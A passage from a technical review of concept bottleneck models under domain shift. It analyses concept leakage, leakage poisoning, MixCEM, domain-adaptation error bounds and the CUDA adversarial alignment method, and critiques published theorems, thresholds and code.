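| Table with dog → with cat | 83.2 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 78.0 |

Pruning never improved the linear model. In the first row, its accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while accuracy on the other four classes stayed the same or rose slightly. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat.

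That cannot be the whole explanation, because the test photographs showed dogs. If the model had relied on a cat being present, it would have failed before pruning, yet it recognised 78% of the beds. Most photographs probably received a moderate "cat" score whether or not they contained a cat. On another dataset, Bénard and colleagues found that 90% of the raw scores lay between 11 and 19, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match, so a concept's absence does not produce a score near zero. A linear model multiplies that moderate score by a large weight and adds the result to the score for "bed". Pruning removes this addition, which leaves the "bed" score too low to exceed those of the other classes, as happened with "waterbird" in the example.

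The Hoeffding model's curves would reduce this problem. If the "cat" curve is still near zero at a moderate score, deleting it changes little. The model's accuracy on beds fell only from 87% to 82% after pruning. But pruning rarely improved this model either, so the experiment shows that the edit harms it less, not that the edit repairs the shift.

Bénard and colleagues also pruned background concepts from the Waterbirds models. Without retraining, the Hoeffding model's accuracy rose to 97.7% for landbirds on water but fell to 11.7% for waterbirds on land and 36.1% for waterbirds on water. The model now classified most birds as landbirds, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to poor calibration after the pruning.

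Their linear result is harder to accept. They report exactly 100% accuracy on both source pairings and exactly 0% on both reversed pairings, and interpret this as a trivial predictor with no useful signal left. But a predictor that always gave the same answer would be right about all the birds of one class and wrong about all the others. A model would get the reported accuracies by following the background perfectly, which is surprising because every background concept had been removed. Either the remaining scores still carried information about the background or the table contains an error, and the round figures make an error more likely.

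### How a concept score carries extra information

A concept's score can leak information about the label through its exact value. Suppose joint training produces a "webbed feet" score of 0.95 for gulls and 0.75 for ducks. Both scores correctly indicate that the concept is present. But if the label predictor gives this concept a weight of 10 for "gull", the difference of 0.2 gives gulls 2 more points of evidence for that label than ducks. Joint training encourages such differences because they reduce the label loss.

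Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to leakage in 2021, soon after CBMs returned to use.

Sequential training prevents the label loss from changing the concept predictor, but leakage can still occur. The concept predictor might give a score of 0.99 when the feet are visible and 0.85 when they are hidden and it has to infer them from the water. The label predictor can then learn that 0.85 usually means water, and use the background even though no concept represents it.

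Havasi and colleagues proposed a stricter bottleneck in 2022, in which each concept is either 0 or 1. Rounding prevents the label predictor from using the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. It also removes legitimate information about the concept predictor's certainty, and it doesn't help a model with too few concepts.

Designers have therefore often deliberately added a second route for information. Mahinpei and colleagues' hybrid model places unlabelled numbers next to the concept scores. Residual terms and concept embeddings serve the same purpose.

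Leakage makes a model more fragile under a shift because the label predictor depends on exact scores. If blur lowers the gulls' score from 0.95 to 0.75, the label predictor receives the value it learned to associate with ducks.

### Measuring leakage

More recent work distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In concept-task leakage, a concept's score contains information about the label that no concept on the list represents, as when the score for "webbed feet" also indicates which species has them. In interconcept leakage, one concept's score contains information about another concept on the list, as when the "webbed feet" score also indicates whether there is water in the background and "water" is a separate concept.

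Bénard and colleagues measure the second kind by adding decoys, which are irrelevant concepts whose scores are distorted, noisy copies of real concept scores. They then train the label predictor and count how many of the concepts it selects are decoys. With an average of five concepts per class, decoys made up 78% of the concepts the linear model selected on Waterbirds and 72% on CUB, compared with 0% and 24% for the Hoeffding model.

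They argue that linear models give weight to decoys because the true relation between a concept and a class is usually nonlinear. A linear model can approximate a curve only by adding up several related scores, and a distorted copy of a useful score can be one of them. The Hoeffding model can instead fit a curve to the original concept. In theory, its decomposition gives no weight to a concept that adds nothing to the relevant ones.

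The main test suits the Hoeffding model particularly well because the decoys in it are truncated copies, a kind of nonlinear version that a linear model lacks. When Bénard and colleagues used squared copies instead, the gap between the models almost disappeared on Waterbirds. With ten concepts per class, decoys made up 17% of the linear model's selection and 14% of the Hoeffding model's. The gap remained large on some other datasets.

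They also inspected the models without decoys, and those results are easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear model counted "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog. It used 13 clearly irrelevant concepts as positive evidence, and deleting them reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The Hoeffding model used five, and deleting those reduced its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%.

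Neither model prevents concept-task leakage. On satellite images, both used water-related concepts as evidence for forest. Bénard and colleagues suspect that the blue-green colour of forests causes errors in the concept scores, which come from an image-text model. A decoy test would not find this fault, because it checks which scores the label predictor uses and assumes that the original scores measure the concepts they are named after.

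### Why corrections stop helping

If a shift makes an x-ray noisy but still readable, a radiologist can intervene by correcting the concepts that the model got wrong. Interventions should therefore be especially useful after a shift, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that they often fail in models with a second route for information, and called the cause leakage poisoning.

In a plain CBM, correcting a concept replaces its predicted value with a constant. Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor f receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In a hybrid model, the unlabelled numbers still come from the noisy image, and so does the residual in a post-hoc model. The vectors in a concept embedding model also come from the noisy image, because a correction selects between them without changing them. This leaked information helped on source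 images, but it now consists of values that f was not trained on, and correcting the concepts does not remove it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixel values fully on or off, to at most 10% of the values in each test image. They then replaced randomly chosen concepts with their true values, correcting related concepts together where the groups were known. The species accuracies on CUB, in percent, show the effect of the residual clearly:

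| Model | Clean, no corrections | Noisy, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 71.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0 | 3.8 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | 71.8 | 4.3 | 88.1 | 50.3 |

The residual improves accuracy on clean images, with or without corrections. On noisy images with every concept corrected, it lowers accuracy by more than 33 percentage points. Concept embeddings have a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, a fully corrected concept embedding model was 90.6% accurate on clean images and 75.3% on noisy ones, while a plain CBM reached 89.3% on both.

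The plain CBM's 98% accuracy on noisy bird images depends on CUB giving every image of a species the same concept labels, so supplying all 112 values nearly identifies the species. The experiment also takes its corrections from the dataset, whereas a person would have to read them from the noisy photograph. Correcting only a few concepts is more realistic but helps less. With a fifth of the concept groups corrected, the plain CBM reached 38% on noisy images and the residual model about 10%.

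Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a minimum standard for such cases, which they call bounded intervenability. For any test distribution and any set S of corrected concepts with values c_S, the model should satisfy

expected probability of the correct label after correction ≥ E[P(y | c_S)]

where the right-hand side is what an ideal classifier would achieve on ordinary data if it knew only the corrected concepts and never saw the image. A model that falls below this bound would do better to ignore the image. They estimate the bound with a small network trained on true concept values, some of them hidden at random.

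### A bypass that shrinks with uncertainty

Plain CBMs respond well to corrections but lose accuracy when important concepts are missing from the list. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, the plain CBM was 56.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 74.4% for the concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM) to combine the concept embedding model's accuracy with the plain CBM's response to corrections. MixCEM keeps a bypass but reduces it when a concept prediction is uncertain.

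For each concept i, MixCEM learns two global vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It also computes two residual vectors from the image x. It combines the two kinds as

vᵢ⁺(x) = gᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x)

and does the same for "absent". Here gᵢ⁺ is the global vector, rᵢ⁺(x) the residual, and p̂ᵢ the predicted probability that the concept is present. H is the entropy of that prediction, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p̂ᵢ is 0.5. At a probability of 0.97 the model keeps about 81% of the residual, and at 0.60 only about 3%. Mixing the "present" and "absent" vectors, and correcting a concept, then work as in the earlier concept embedding model.

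The training loss has three parts:

L = L_label(f(v), y) + λ_c L_concept(p̂, c) + λ_p L_label(f(g), y)

The first two are the usual label and concept errors. In the third, f has to predict the label using only the global vectors selected by the true concepts, so it learns to predict without the image-dependent residuals. Training also drops residuals at random, and the trained model averages its predictions over 50 random selections of residuals.

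After training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recalibrate the concept probabilities on held-out source images, so that a prediction of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. This matters because an overconfident model would let too much of the residual through.

### How well MixCEM responds to corrections

On clean images, MixCEM's label accuracy was close to the concept embedding model's on all six tasks, and at worst about two percentage points below the best concept-based model's. With 22 bird concepts, its label accuracy was 74.5%. Its concept predictions were slightly worse than the best model's on four tasks, so the design does not improve the explanation a person sees before making any corrections.

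The gains on noisy images came mostly from corrections. On a task with 50 animal classes and only nine labelled concepts, MixCEM was 16.7% accurate on noisy photographs without corrections and 83.7% accurate with all nine concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 48% over the concept embedding model on this task. MixCEM also exceeded their estimate of the accuracy achievable from the nine concepts alone, so some of the information from the noisy image must still have been useful. Its accuracy did not recover fully, as it reached 98.0% on clean images with the same corrections.

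Among the models designed to cope with missing concepts, only MixCEM usually stayed near or above the minimum standard. It fell below that standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on a face-recognition task. Both datasets have unreliable concept labels, because a model generated the ones for CIFAR-10 and people judged subjective features in the faces.

MixCEM also did better when the researchers blurred, rotated or shrank the images. In another test, they trained models on handwritten digits to predict whether the sum of 11 digits exceeded a threshold, then tested them on photographed house numbers. With all available concepts corrected, MixCEM scored about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model on a ranking measure, but only about 3 points higher than a probabilistic CBM that also uses fixed concept vectors. The 31-point gap is probably misleading, because the researchers had trouble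 getting the concept embedding model to work on this task.

Without corrections, MixCEM's benefit was small. With 22 bird concepts and noise in 5% of the pixel values, it classified 29.7% of the photographs correctly, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Both models were about 74% accurate on clean images.

The entropy rule can fail when a misleading background makes concept predictions more certain. Noise tests are unlikely to reveal this failure because noise tends to make the predictions less certain, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed. If the model gives a landbird on a lake a probability of 0.97 for "webbed feet", it keeps most of the residual, which is likely to be misleading for that image. Calibration on source images cannot prevent this, because water does predict webbed feet in those images.

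Results on TravelingBirds fit this concern. Koh and colleagues made this version of CUB by pasting each bird onto a background tied to its species in training and a different one at test time. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, move from aircraft carriers to saunas. With the full concept list and no corrections, plain, hybrid and probabilistic CBMs were all more accurate than MixCEM on the changed backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed concept representations protect a model from using the background. That explains the results for the plain and probabilistic models, but not for the hybrid one, which also has a bypass. MixCEM was the most accurate when the concept list was incomplete.

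Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained MixCEM without the concept loss by setting λ_c to zero. Its concept predictions became worse, but its label accuracy still rose strongly when they supplied the true concepts. The third part of the training loss had trained the label predictor to use correct concepts, whatever the concept predictor produced. For any model, including an adversarially aligned one, a good response to corrections is therefore evidence about the label predictor, and the concept predictions need a separate check against the true concepts.

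## What error bounds say about adaptation

Nobody can check a model's target predictions during adaptation, so researchers try to prove an upper limit on the target error, called an error bound, from quantities they can mostly measure without target labels. These bounds have shaped the methods that repair CBMs, but they usually limit errors in the predicted labels, not in the predicted concepts.

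### The standard bound

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h that answers a yes-or-no question,

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + η

Here e_S(h) and e_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently classifiers of the same type can behave in the two domains. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers.

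The last term, η, is the lowest combined source and target error that a single classifier of this type can achieve. If η is large, no such classifier is accurate in both domains, and training on source labels is unlikely to produce a good classifier for the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the smallest total error. On target images, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d(S, T) more often in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

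The domain classifier described earlier as a warning sign for concept banks estimates this divergence from unlabelled images. Using a finite sample adds a correction to the bound. For a linear classifier on 999 features, with 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain, the correction alone is about 5.6 at 95% confidence, well above the maximum possible error rate of 1. For image models, then, the bound shows which quantities matter but rarely gives a usable number.

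The bound applies to concepts as well as labels, so the earlier webbed-feet example can illustrate η. In that example, the feet were hidden in 40% of the photographs, and the link between water and webbed feet was exactly reversed in the target domain. When the feet are hidden, any answer based on the background is as likely to be right in one domain as wrong in the other. The two error rates on these photographs therefore add up to 100%, so η is 40% over all photographs.

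The rule that used the feet when they were visible and the background otherwise was wrong on 2% of source photographs and 38% of target photographs. The bound allows a target error of 42% plus half the divergence. The photographs with hidden feet don't reveal the problem, because half of them show water in each domain.

### Adding the concept error

Xu and colleagues adapted the bound to concept embedding models. The classifier h is now the label predictor, and its input v is the combined embedding of all the concepts. In the source domain, where the true concepts are known, one can also build an ideal embedding vᶜ, which uses each concept's true value cᵢ in place of the predicted probability ĉᵢ. Their bound is

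e_T(h) ≤ e_Sᶜ(h) + ½ d(Sᶜ, T) + ηᶜ + R · E_S‖ĉ − c‖

The superscript c marks quantities that use the ideal source embeddings. The new term is a constant R times the average distance between predicted and true concepts in the source domain.

This term comes from comparing the two embeddings. For one concept, subtracting the ideal mixture from the actual one gives

vᵢ − vᵢᶜ = (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)(vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻)

If a raven is large and the model gives "large size" a probability of 0.3, the embedding misses its ideal position by 0.7 times the distance between the "present" and "absent" vectors. Let M be an upper limit on that distance for every concept and image. Then

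‖v − vᶜ‖ ≤ M ‖ĉ − c‖

Xu and colleagues also assume that label predictors are Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. Replacing v with vᶜ then changes one predictor's output by at most LM‖ĉ − c‖, and changes the gap between two predictors' outputs by at most twice that. They make this replacement three times in the proof, and in two of them they treat the true labelling rule as a Lipschitz predictor too. Each replacement contributes at most 2LM times the average concept distance, so R can be as large as 6LM.

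However, the proof doesn't need these replacements. Ben-David and colleagues' argument works for any two domains, and the ideal source embeddings with their labels can serve as one of them. Applying it directly gives

e_T(h) ≤ e_Sᶜ(h) + ½ d(Sᶜ, T) + ηᶜ

This is Xu and colleagues' bound without the concept term. Their proof introduces that term by taking an extra step through the actual source embeddings.

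Concept error does matter when someone tries to measure the divergence. A domain classifier that sees embeddings built from predicted concepts in both domains estimates d(S, T), not d(Sᶜ, T). By the same Lipschitz argument,

½ d(Sᶜ, T) ≤ ½ d(S, T) + 2LM · E_S‖ĉ − c‖

If the source concepts are poor, the domain classifier can fail to distinguish the two domains even when the ideal source embeddings are far from the target ones. But anyone who also measures the label error on the actual source embeddings can use the original bound, which has no concept term. The theorem therefore doesn't show that more accurate source concepts reduce label errors in the target.

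There is also a technical gap, because the divergence counts how often two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, but these label predictors output probabilities. Two predictors could differ by 0.1 on every source image and by 0.9 on every target image, and the count would be 100% in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves a lemma that would close this gap by counting how often two outputs differ by more than a threshold, using the threshold at which this count differs most between the domains.

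### What the bound leaves open

Xu and colleagues' bound does not include concept error in the target domain, so even if it guaranteed zero label error, the predicted concepts could be wrong. Suppose every waterbird has either webbed feet or a hooked bill, but never both, landbirds have neither, and the label predictor gives the two concepts equal weight. A model that swaps the two concepts in the target domain would label every bird correctly but give a false explanation for every waterbird.

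*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* applies the original bound separately to each concept in a concept bank. The paper treats η as negligible on the assumption that the probability of a concept given the image is the same in both datasets. This assumption fails in the webbed-feet example, where water behind hidden feet suggests webbing in one domain and no webbing in the other. Even when the assumption holds, η may not be negligible, because the shared rule may be too complicated for a linear concept predictor or the image may not show enough to determine the concept.

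Measuring η requires target labels, which unsupervised adaptation lacks. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, point out that η depends on the representation, so a method that learns the representation can reduce the first two terms of the bound while increasing the third.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is right everywhere, so η is 0. Suppose the representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can distinguish them. But the source label is now 1 above ½, and the target label is 1 below ½. Any rule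 is right about each point in exactly one domain, so η rises to 1, and a model that is perfect on the source gets every target label wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces η with the difference between the two domains' true labelling rules, which is easier to interpret but still depends on target labels. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) criticised existing bounds because they cannot be estimated from samples, and proposed one with estimators for changes in both the inputs and the labelling. Estimating a change in labelling requires some target labels or an assumption that replaces them, so their bound seems better suited to auditing a model on a few annotated target images than to adapting it without target labels.

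The constant R is another difficulty. Xu and colleagues defend the Lipschitz assumption by noting that standard neural network layers satisfy it, but this only shows that some L exists. In a model that responds strongly to interventions, L can't be small relative to M. If correcting one concept moves the predicted probability from 0 to 1, then LM is at least 1 and 6LM is at least 6. Koh and colleagues' joint model produced roughly four confidently wrong concepts per bird photograph, and four such errors make ‖ĉ − c‖ equal to 2. If the average distance were that large, the concept term would be at least 12, far above any possible error rate.

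Finally, the analysis covers only two classes. Xu and colleagues leave the extension to more classes for future work, so among their bird datasets the theorem applies to Waterbirds-2 but not to the two versions with 200 species.

### When labels are more common in one domain

The upper bound suggests making the source and target representations as similar as possible, which is the idea behind adversarial alignment. Zhao and colleagues proved that this has a cost when the labels are not equally frequent in both domains. For yes-or-no labels,

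e_S + e_T ≥ ½ (J(y_S, y_T) − J(z_S, z_T))²

J is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The first J compares the true label frequencies, and the second compares the representations z that the label predictor receives. The bound applies when the first is at least as large as the second.

A label predictor cannot make two distributions more different than they are in its input. If the representations have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predicted labels. When the true label frequencies differ between domains, the predicted frequencies therefore can't match both. This holds even with a separate encoder for each domain, because both encoders feed the same label predictor.

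Zhao and colleagues trained an adversarial method on three datasets of handwritten and photographed digits with different label frequencies. Target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the lower bound but doesn't prove that the different label frequencies caused it. Training could also have matched source digits with the wrong target digits. This happens in the example with single numbers, even though the labels there are equally frequent in both domains and the lower bound is zero.

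*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a bound of this type that better alignment means worse joint error. The bound shows only that better alignment raises the minimum possible joint error. A model whose error is well above that minimum can still improve as alignment improves.

### The same argument for one concept

For a single concept there is a simpler and much stronger version. Let p_S and p_T be the true frequencies of the concept in the two domains, and suppose that alignment forces the model to predict it with the same frequency q in both. A model that predicts "present" for 30% of images when the concept is present in 20% must be wrong on at least 10% of them. In general, the concept error in a domain is at least the difference between the predicted and true frequencies, so

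concept error in S + concept error in T ≥ |q − p_S| + |q − p_T| ≥ |p_S − p_T|

The same inequality holds for probabilities if "error" means the average absolute difference between ĉ and c.

Brown birds make up 19% of Xu and colleagues' source data and 17% of their target data, so the source and target errors for that concept sum to at least 2 percentage points, which is probably tolerable. If a concept were present in 60% of source images and 20% of target images (invented figures), the two errors would sum to at least 40 points.

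The source images have concept labels, so training will tend to keep the source error low and leave most of the unavoidable error in the target. In the extreme case the model makes no source errors, and q equals p_S. The table shows the best possible target results in that case, along with the minimum total error from both arguments:

| | 19% in source, 17% in target | 60% in source, 20% in target |
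|---|---|---|
| Minimum total error, simple argument | 2 points | 40 points |
| Minimum total error, Zhao and colleagues' bound | 0.02 points | 6.2 points |
| Highest possible target concept accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| Highest possible target concept F1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, the model predicts "present" for 60 of every 100 target images when only 20 contain the concept. Even if it finds all 20, the other 40 "present" predictions are wrong.

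Wu and colleagues prove that if a classifier makes no source errors and the source and target representations match exactly, its target error is at least the difference in label frequencies between the two domains. In their example, half the source animals are dogs but only a quarter of the target animals are, so target accuracy can't exceed 75%.

Fairness research uses the same argument, with two groups of people in place of two domains. According to *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), if a representation forces equal rates of positive predictions, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference between the groups' true rates of positive labels. If those rates are 60% and 20%, at least one group has an error rate of at least 20%.

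In a plain CBM, matching the distribution of concept scores across domains also makes the predicted concept frequencies equal. Xu and colleagues argue that aligning embeddings does the same in their model, because an embedding contains all the information in its concept's predicted probability. The mixing formula doesn't guarantee this, since different vectors mixed with different probabilities can give the same embedding. But the argument applies to the extent that the label predictor, or a person, can read the concept from the embedding.

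Part of Xu and colleagues' analysis of their training method assumes that labels are independent of the domain. This rules out differences between domains in the proportions of labels, but not of concepts. For example, two domains can both be half waterbirds and half landbirds but have different shares of brown birds.

### How much difference to allow

If the predicted frequencies may differ by up to s, the minimum total concept error falls to |p_S − p_T| − s, or to zero once s reaches the true difference. That difference is 2 percentage points for the brown birds and 40 for the concept with frequencies of 60% and 20%.

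Wu and colleagues express the allowance as a ratio. Instead of requiring identical representations, they limit how much more common any representation may be in the target than in the source:

p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

The concept that falls from 60% to 20% goes from being absent 40% of the time to 80%, so a model that is right in both domains needs a ratio of at least 2. For the brown birds, absence rises only from 81% to 83%, so a ratio of about 1.03 is enough.

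The right allowance depends on how common the concept is in the target domain, which a developer without target concept labels doesn't know. If the allowance is too small, some errors are unavoidable. A larger allowance makes a correct solution possible, but Wu and colleagues point out that training may still find a solution that meets the same condition while matching target images with the wrong source class.

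## Aligning concept representations with a domain classifier

Adversarial alignment is meant to reduce the divergence term of the error bound during training. A domain classifier learns to distinguish source representations from target ones, while the network that produces the representations learns to make them harder to tell apart. Ganin and Lempitsky described the technique in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and developed it with coauthors in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). Xu and colleagues apply it to concept embeddings in a method called Concept-based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation (CUDA).

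### Reversing a gradient

The original design has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. The label predictor learns from labelled source images. The domain classifier learns from both domains and needs no annotation, because an image's domain is the dataset it came from. Training adjusts the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

Standard training software lowers every loss it is given. Ganin and Lempitsky got around this with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. Features pass through it unchanged on the way forward. On the way back, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ:

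R(z) = z, dR/dz = −λI

No real function has both properties, so *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* calls R a "pseudo-function".

Suppose a target image has a single feature z = 1, and the domain classifier computes the probability that the image is from the target domain as σ(2z) ≈ 0.88, where σ is the sigmoid function. The gradient of the domain loss with respect to z is about −0.24, so ordinary training would increase z and make the image easier to recognise as a target image. Reversing the gradient and scaling it by λ = 0.3 gives about +0.07, so training lowers z instead. The domain classifier's weights are still updated with the unreversed gradient, to recover the lost accuracy.

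The simplest way to add concepts is to train another layer to predict them from the shared features. Xu and colleagues built this as a baseline. Its label predictor still takes the shared features as input and can predict labels without using the concepts, so the model isn't a bottleneck. In CUDA, the label predictor and the domain classifier both take the concept embeddings as input.

### From image to prediction in CUDA

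CUDA first passes an image through a pretrained backbone Φ, a ResNet-50 for bird photographs and a ResNet-18 for digits and skin images. It then follows the concept embedding model. Linear embedding layers produce a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, a small concept network computes the concept's probability ĉᵢ, and the mixed vectors for all the concepts together form v.

The label predictor F computes the class from v, and the domain classifier D uses v to compute the probability that the image came from the target domain. Source and target images pass through the same weights, so the model predicts concepts for target images even though they are unlabelled.

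Training uses three losses:

| Loss | Images | Labels needed | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss L_p (cross-entropy) | source | class | label predictor, embedding layers, concept network, backbone |
| Concept loss L_c (binary cross-entropy, averaged over concepts) | source | every concept | embedding layers, concept network, backbone |
| Domain loss L_d (binary cross-entropy) | source and target | which dataset the image is from | domain classifier (lowers it); embedding layers, concept network and backbone (raise it) |

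A training step draws one batch from each domain and computes all three losses. It updates D to lower L_d, then updates everything else to lower

L_total = L_p + λ_c L_c − λ_d min(L_d, τ)

The threshold τ relaxes the alignment. While L_d is below τ, the minus sign means that minimizing the objective increases L_d, which brings the embeddings of the two domains closer together. Once L_d reaches τ, the last term is constant and has zero gradient, so only the label and concept losses still affect the embeddings. D always trains on the uncapped loss. If an implementation based on gradient reversal used one capped loss for both D and the encoder, D would also stop learning at τ.

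Xu and colleagues set λ_c to 5 for birds and digits and to 10 for skin, and λ_d to 0.3 for birds and 0.1 for the rest.

### Why bird-part concepts might steer the alignment

The domain loss rewards the encoder (everything that turns an image into v) for removing differences between domains, whatever information is lost. In the source half of Waterbirds-2, webbed feet appear with water backgrounds, and in the target half they appear with land backgrounds. Each feature can be equally common in both domains, in which case D can identify the domain only from the combination. The encoder can remove that combination by discarding information about either the background or the feet.

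Training an ordinary domain-adversarial network favors dropping the feet and keeping the background. The background alone predicts every source label, so the label loss stays low, and the two domains look alike if the same share of images in each shows water. The model then gets every target label wrong even though its training losses look excellent.

The concept loss in CUDA penalizes that choice. An encoder can use water to predict "waterbird", but not to predict whether a particular bird has a black beak or a brown wing. If it has to predict many bird parts, it must keep information about the bird, and dropping the background becomes the lower-loss way to confuse D. This argument depends on the concept list, because with concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the concept loss would reward keeping the background.

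### What the domain loss measures

The cap has an exact meaning if the domain classifier is as good as possible. Let p_S(v) and p_T(v) be the densities of the embeddings in the two domains, and suppose that training draws equally many images from each. For a fixed encoder, the best possible classifier outputs

D*(v) = p_T(v) / (p_S(v) + p_T(v))

which is the true probability that an embedding v came from the target. Its loss is the average of two terms, one per domain:

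L_d = −½ E_S[log(1 − D*)] − ½ E_T[log D*]

Write m for the average of the two densities, (p_S + p_T)/2. Then 1 − D* is p_S/(2m) and D* is p_T/(2m). Each factor of 2 contributes ½ log 2, and what remains is the average log-ratio between a domain's density and m, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

L_d = log 2 − ½ KL(p_S ‖ m) − ½ KL(p_T ‖ m) = log 2 − JSD(p_S, p_T)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance used in the lower bound above, but on a scale from 0 to log 2 instead of 0 to 1. With natural logarithms, log 2 is about 0.693 nats. The loss of D* is 0.693 if the domains are identical, because D* can do no better than chance, and zero if they don't overlap, because D* is always right.

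### The relaxation theorem

Putting this result into the capped loss shows what the encoder is trying to maximise:

min(log 2 − JSD(p_S, p_T), τ)

Xu and colleagues' theorem says that this reaches its maximum if and only if JSD(p_S, p_T) = log 2 − τ. The "only if" is wrong. The maximum is τ (for any τ up to log 2), and the expression equals τ whenever log 2 − JSD is at least τ. The correct condition is

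JSD(p_S, p_T) ≤ log 2 − τ

Identical domains are the clearest counterexample. Their divergence is zero, so the expression equals min(log 2, τ) = τ, its maximum.

With the corrected inequality, relaxation only stops penalising small differences between the domains. A model that forces every concept to the same frequency in both domains also satisfies the inequality. The equality would instead have preserved a set amount of difference, and we could expect the predicted concept frequencies to differ roughly as the true ones do.

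The equality may still describe some trained models. If the label and concept losses pull the domains apart, the domain loss pushes them back together until it reaches τ, and the divergence can settle near the limit. But that depends on the label and concept losses, and the theorem analyses a simplified game between the encoder and the domain classifier that leaves them out.

### The published thresholds

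The tolerance, log 2 − τ, is the largest divergence that the capped loss leaves unpenalised. Xu and colleagues list a threshold for each of nine transfers. The digit transfers use MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (house numbers). The skin transfers use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest skin) to VI (darkest).

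| τ | Transfers | Tolerance (nats) | Largest unpenalised gap in one concept's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | skin I–II → III–IV | 0.39 | 82 points |
| 0.5 | Waterbirds-2 | 0.19 | 60 points |
| 0.6 | MNIST → MNIST-M, MNIST → USPS | 0.09 | 42 points |
| 0.7 | Waterbirds-200, Waterbirds-CUB, SVHN → MNIST, skin III–IV → V–VI, skin III–IV → I–II | none | 0 points |

The last column translates the tolerance into concept frequencies. At a threshold of 0.6, for example, a concept could be present in 71% of source embeddings and 29% of target embeddings without any penalty, provided nothing else differed. (This treats the concept as something that can be read off the embedding with certainty.)

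These allowances are large compared with the differences that motivate them. The two-point difference in brown birds is a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Even 112 concepts that each differed this much, and varied independently within each domain, would together produce a divergence of less than 0.04 nats. The invented concept that fell from 60% to 20% produces a divergence of 0.086 nats, just within the tolerance at 0.6.

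Five of the nine transfers use τ = 0.7, which would make the tolerance negative. With natural logarithms, the best domain classifier's loss never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693, so the cap never applies to it and min(L_d, 0.7) equals L_d. At the optimum, these five transfers therefore use ordinary adversarial alignment, with no relaxation. The theorem doesn't cover them because it requires τ to be at most log 2.

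The cap can still take effect during training, because a real domain classifier may do worse than chance for a while. One that gives every image a 56% probability of being from the target has a loss of just over 0.7. Without a cap, the encoder's objective would keep improving as the loss rose further and D became confidently wrong. The cap may make training steadier, but it doesn't account for differences in concept frequencies.

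The thresholds also don't match the differences they are supposed to accommodate. Waterbirds-2 and Waterbirds-200 differ only in their class labels, yet one has a tolerance of 0.19 and the other has none. For skin, the transfer from I–II to III–IV has the widest tolerance, and the reverse transfer has none. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric, so the true concept frequencies are equally far apart in both directions. The threshold looks more like a tuning parameter than an estimate of how much the domains differ. Tuning it by target accuracy would require target labels, which unsupervised adaptation is meant to do without.

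### The released code and the scale of the loss

xmed-lab's *CUDA*, the official code release, includes a sample command for training on a Waterbirds folder whose name ends in "dann-2". It sets τ to 0.7, whereas the paper lists 0.5 for Waterbirds-2. The learning rate and both loss weights in the command match the paper. The command may only be an illustration, but anyone who uses it to reproduce the Waterbirds-2 result could be training with a different amount of relaxation from the published one.

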